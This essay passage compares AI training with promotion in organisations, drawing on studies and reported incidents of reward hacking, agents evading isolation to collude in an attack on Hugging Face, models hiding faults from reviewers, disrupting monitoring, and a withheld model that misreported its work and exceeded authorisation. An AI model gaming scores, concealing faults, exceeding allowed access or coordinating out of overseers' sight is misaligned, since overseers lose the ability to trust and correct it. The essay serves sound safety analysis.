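Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely do unintended things to score well on tasks, such as training on the questions in a test or playing down problems in their work, and describes this behaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. This fits the model, but a kludge could produce the same behaviour. The difference matters because a capable fitness-seeker might manipulate people if that became the best way to get a high score, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

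This model relies less on assumptions about organizations than the other arguments do. In the follow-up, one of the model's two authors acknowledges that it leaves out what happens when AI systems reflect on their aims, which might be the main influence on their motives. The same author expects AI systems to influence one another's motives during use, much as culture shapes what people want, particularly once the systems have better memory and can communicate more. If so, a system could change during use, as Michels thought party officials did after they took office, and records of its behavior in training would not show the change.

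## How selection in AI training differs from promotion

Promoting an engineer leaves the person roughly the same, but training changes an AI model's behaviour. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict human-written text. In a later stage called *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Some differences between training and promotion make AI systems more likely to seek influence, while others make them less likely to.

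### Many rounds on one candidate

Suppose that a model flatters the grader in 1% of its answers. In each round it writes two answers to every question, the grader keeps the better one, and training adjusts the model until its new answers have the same mix as those the grader kept. If a flattering answer beats a plain one 55% of the time, the share of flattering answers changes from $p$ to

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times 0.55$$

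The share rises only from 1% to 1.6% in five rounds, but it passes 50% in the 48th. An office that promoted the winner of each pair would follow the same formula, but each round would eliminate half the candidates, so 48 rounds would need about 280 trillion recruits to start with. Training doesn't run out of candidates, because the adjusted model keeps writing new answers that resemble the earlier winners, a form of inheritance that promotion lacks.

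Weak preferences therefore matter much more in training than in promotion. Training makes influence-seeking more common if it raises the score even slightly, and less common if it lowers the score. If flattering answers won only 45% of the time, their 1% share would shrink to less than 0.01% over the same 48 rounds. Training also can't reinforce a behaviour that the model never tries, however well it would have scored.

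Developers can also restrict how a model changes during training, whereas no employer can limit how a manager's character changes in office. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. The direction of the training adjustments changed more in runs that led to shortcuts than in clean runs. When the researchers allowed only the kinds of adjustment seen in clean runs, they delayed the use of shortcuts by models training on mathematical problems but did not prevent it.

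### What carries over to the next contest

A manager who wins a promotion enters the next contest with a bigger team and people who owe her favours. Stalin's control of appointments helped him choose the people who elected him. But in most AI training, each attempt at a task starts afresh, and the model loses any access or allies it gained in the last one. Gaining them helps only if it raises the score before the attempt ends. Training is therefore less likely to produce a model that seeks lasting influence, since seeking it takes effort and doesn't raise the model's scores in later attempts.

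A model that made itself hard to replace could still spread after release, even if no training task had rewarded that, because companies tend to keep the models that customers depend on and to build new ones from them.

The separation between attempts can also fail. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has said that its agents began using unauthorized message boards during training in May 2026. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools. A message can outlast the attempt that produced it. If it helped later attempts score well, training could reward agents for cooperating across attempts that the developers meant to keep separate.

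### Where the motives come from

People already want status when they start work, probably in part because they inherited the desire from ancestors who benefited from it. A language model has no such ancestors and starts with patterns learned from human text, some of which reinforcement learning then strengthens. It is therefore less likely to want rank from the start, but it can learn to imitate the many schemers and cheats described in that text.

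Training documents can change a model's behavior before it receives any reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports training four open models on about 70,000 invented documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks. Two of the models then behaved worse on tests of general misconduct, before receiving any reward for cheating. The other two showed no clear change, and an earlier study by the AI company Anthropic had found no such effect in its own model.

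### What the selector can see

A boss sees a small part of what a manager does and can't replay events to find out how she would have acted unobserved. Developers can record a model's actions, put it in the same situation many times and change one detail. They can also read the text in which many models work through a problem before acting, and compare a model with its earlier versions. An employer couldn't find out which bonus taught a manager to lie. For AI, METR wants investigators to ask whether specific training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

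All this makes influence-seeking less likely to survive if developers inspect the model and act on what they find. But the model may be aware of the inspection. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that large models can reason about how developers evaluate them.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead. In some of Golechha and colleagues' training runs, a model wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated. This happened more often when training penalized the model for drifting far from its starting point. Punishing suspicious reasoning could make the written reasoning even less informative, because a model could avoid the punishment by leaving out the incriminating part. According to METR, OpenAI tries not to train on this text.

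### Copies instead of colleagues

Rivals, courts, resignation and death all limit how much one ambitious person can control. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and age does not force them to stop working. Together they resemble a faction of identical members.

Members of human factions can compete for the same post, and in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, distrust restrains them. Copies of an AI model may have less reason to distrust each other, although copies working on different tasks can still have different goals. If training produces an influence-seeking model, copying makes the pattern more likely to spread and harder to restrain by setting one copy against another. Copying also makes the pattern easier to remove once someone notices it, because developers can correct or withdraw every copy, while a party that expels one schemer still has to find the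 others.

### A candidate who hides faults

Suppose an engineer finds a fault in her work just before a review. If she reports it, the reviewer gives her 6 out of 10. If she hides it, she gets 10 when he misses it and 0 when he finds it. He finds a quarter of hidden faults, so she averages 7.5 by hiding them.

The company rewards concealment in each review, but it fires anyone caught hiding a fault. If every promotion involves one review, only 24% of engineers who always hide faults will keep their jobs through five promotions.

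Now suppose that the candidate is a model. When the reviewer catches it, the attempt scores 0, training adjusts the numbers slightly, and the model tries again. Concealment still brings 7.5 against 6, so it becomes more common. With enough attempts, the model may also learn what the reviewer looks for. If he always finds one kind of fault, which makes up a quarter of the total, and never finds any other kind, a model that reports that kind and hides the rest will average

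$$0.25 \times 6 + 0.75 \times 10 = 9$$

An engineer who is caught hiding a fault loses his career, while a model that is caught stays in training and learns which faults it has to report to avoid being caught again. By the end of training, the reviewer catches no concealment, so the model looks honest to him.

The developers have a remedy that the company lacks. They can plant faults of every kind in thousands of tasks and count how many the model reports. They can then inspect a quarter of all faults at random and raise the score for reporting one to 8, so that reporting a fault scores higher on average than hiding it. Raising the score would not be enough if some kinds of fault were never inspected, because hiding those would still score 10.

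If the company also uses the model as a reviewer, copies of it may all miss the same faults. When three people each miss a fifth of faults independently, fewer than one fault in a hundred will get past all three, but a fifth may get past three copies of one model.

### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task might become ruthless in general, or it might only learn a trick. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned to cheat on the company's own programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this without access to Anthropic's models, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models.

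The models trained on programming problems with three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In the other version, the models knew of the loopholes only from the invented documents. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

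The researchers then gave the models six tests of misconduct in unrelated situations. The table shows some of the runs, including the worst.

| Model | How it learned of the loopholes | Average of six tests | Disrupted monitoring | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
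| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Both | 14.8% | 3% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, second run | Both | 2.3% | 14% | 0% |

Framing a colleague is what one would expect of a ruthless office climber. Some of these rates are alarming, but they mostly reflect one test. In the run that reached 65%, the other five tests together contributed less than a sixth of the total. Disrupting a monitor is closer to seeking influence, because it removes a check, and its rate never exceeded 18% in the runs the researchers tabulated.

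Cheating may not explain all of this either. When the researchers gave some models the same training with the loopholes closed, the smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misconduct. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, behaved better after learning to cheat in the combined version.

A model with a general aim of gaining influence should misbehave in many situations where that would help, unless it was hiding the aim. These results look more like the bundles of narrow habits that Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. But the models are small by current standards, and a more capable one might connect its habits better.

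### Training models to win customers and votes

Dan Hendrycks expects competition to favour deceptive AI systems. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this idea on a small scale with two open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages.

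El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the first, which resembled the pairwise contest described earlier, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In the second, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. A different model then checked the messages for misconduct. The results below are for the second method.

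| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

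Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were told to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small. The "188.6% more disinformation" in El and Zou's summary refers to an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the vote figure is for Llama under the second method and the disinformation figure is for Qwen under the first. Qwen's vote gain under the first method was 2.4 percentage points.

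It is also unclear whether misconduct helped the models win. Under the first method, the share of Qwen's pitches with false claims about products rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its sales hardly changed. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and misconduct in eight of ten cases, but each correlation can include at most three data points, because each model had one untrained and two trained versions.

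Some of the gain in persuasiveness was real. People preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training to those it wrote before in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). So training for popularity can make a model more persuasive and, in most of the cases tested, slightly less honest. None of the tasks gave a model a chance to gain or keep power.

### Who gains influence in groups of agents

Other researchers have put agents in groups to see which ones the others follow. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups sharing a resource that regrew each round but ran out if they took too much. In the basic version, four of the eight agents ran for leader and the other four voted. The researchers had told each candidate how much to value its own gains and the group's.

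When one candidate of each type ran, the two group-minded candidates won between three and four votes per round. The competitive candidate, whose instructions put its own gain first and the group's last, often got none. The voters had good reason to reject it, since with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, groups under a permanent competitive leader lasted an average of 1.1 rounds out of six, compared with 5.8 under a permanent one that valued both its own gains and the group's.

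Faulkner and colleagues also measured informal influence by counting how often agents mentioned each other or chose each other to speak next. The competitive agents scored 63 and the group-minded agents 83, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents also mention those they are criticizing, so a high count for an agent does not necessarily mean that the others followed that agent.

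These elections were easy for the voters, who could read each candidate's plan and remember what had happened in earlier rounds. A selfish candidate who sounds generous is harder to judge. Faulkner and colleagues allowed deception in half of their simulations, and group-minded candidates still won most elections, although self-interested ones became competitive in some groups running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A candidate that follows an instruction to be selfish may also scheme less skilfully than one that training has rewarded for scheming.

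The ability to leave also restrains leaders. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), 30 agents could hand decisions to centres of authority. Doing so saved costs but let the centres exploit their members. Members joined the larger centres for a share of the savings and left when they were exploited, so power kept shifting. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies groups with less protection, in which a dominant agent sees what the others have taken from a shared resource before deciding how much to take. Some groups used the resource sustainably, and others exhausted it.

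An elite can also form without anyone seeking influence. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) finds that in large groups the most active tenth of agents did about a third of the work. The agents tended to take up claims that had already attracted attention, so early leads tended to grow. Similarly, the first people to arrive on the wikis often became administrators. In both cases, a record of who was active is weak evidence of who wanted power.

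### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to fool the scoring program. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

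METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and the agents' written reasoning. They had an AI system identify the reason or reasons given by each of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
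| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to understand the scorer in about 60 of the 100 cases, and to find solutions or other agents' records in about 30. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

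This fits better with what Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers, which pursue a high score or something close to it, than with agents that want power for its own sake. But two-thirds of the agents also cited a general interest in credentials or shared infrastructure as a reason, and control of other people's systems is a kind of power. Christiano's argument doesn't require agents to want power for its own sake, since he worries about influence partly because it is useful for so many other goals.

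The agents also cooperated more than we would expect if each sought only its own score. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing in order to learn something useful to the others, though some of these agents believed they had already ruined their chances and so had little to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, then agreed after others urged it to. A small fraction of agents kept to their own tasks, but METR did not notice any of these agents urging others to do the work that would help everyone.

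A few agents gained a lot of influence over the rest. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) had warned that a small group of agents might control a larger population through communication. In the July incident, one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had worked on something it originated. It had inherited notes from an earlier agent with the same task and had a large budget left. It wrote that the agents should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". Its influence, like that of Michels's party officials, seems to have come more from its information and ability to keep working than from a visible struggle for control.

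The incident also bears on Richard Ngo's suggestion that influence-seekers might police one another. The agents occasionally restrained each other. When one asked the group whether it could email a stranger for access to data, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first complied. But more often, agents set aside their doubts because others were taking part. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

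The figure of 700 out of 1,200 covers only the agents that found the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the others may never have had the chance to join, so the incident doesn't show what share of all the agents would have. Among 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined.

METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour, so the agents' reasons for acting are better documented than the selection that shaped them. Training may have rewarded similar cheating, or the agents may have generalized from a more innocent habit of persisting until a task is done.

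### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done and tended to go beyond what testers had authorized without checking first.

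The model was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. If training rewarded finished tasks, it may have made the model more likely to overreach as well as to persist. A model that goes beyond its instructions to finish a job isn't necessarily seeking power, but it could develop a habit of taking whatever access would help.

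OpenAI rejected this candidate for its conduct even though it got more done, whereas the sales firms that Benson and colleagues studied often put results first. OpenAI's decision is evidence that a selector can avoid putting results first when it measures conduct separately. But one rejection doesn't show how many unsuitable models pass, and the public knows about these tests mainly from what OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal.

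Unlike an employer who turns away a job applicant, an AI developer can keep a model it rejects and retrain it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the problems, use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards correct behaviour. The retraining could make the model more honest, or it could teach the model which kinds of dishonesty the reviewers notice. If OpenAI trains the model on the tests that exposed the deception, better results on those tests won't show which has happened, and the company will need new tests.
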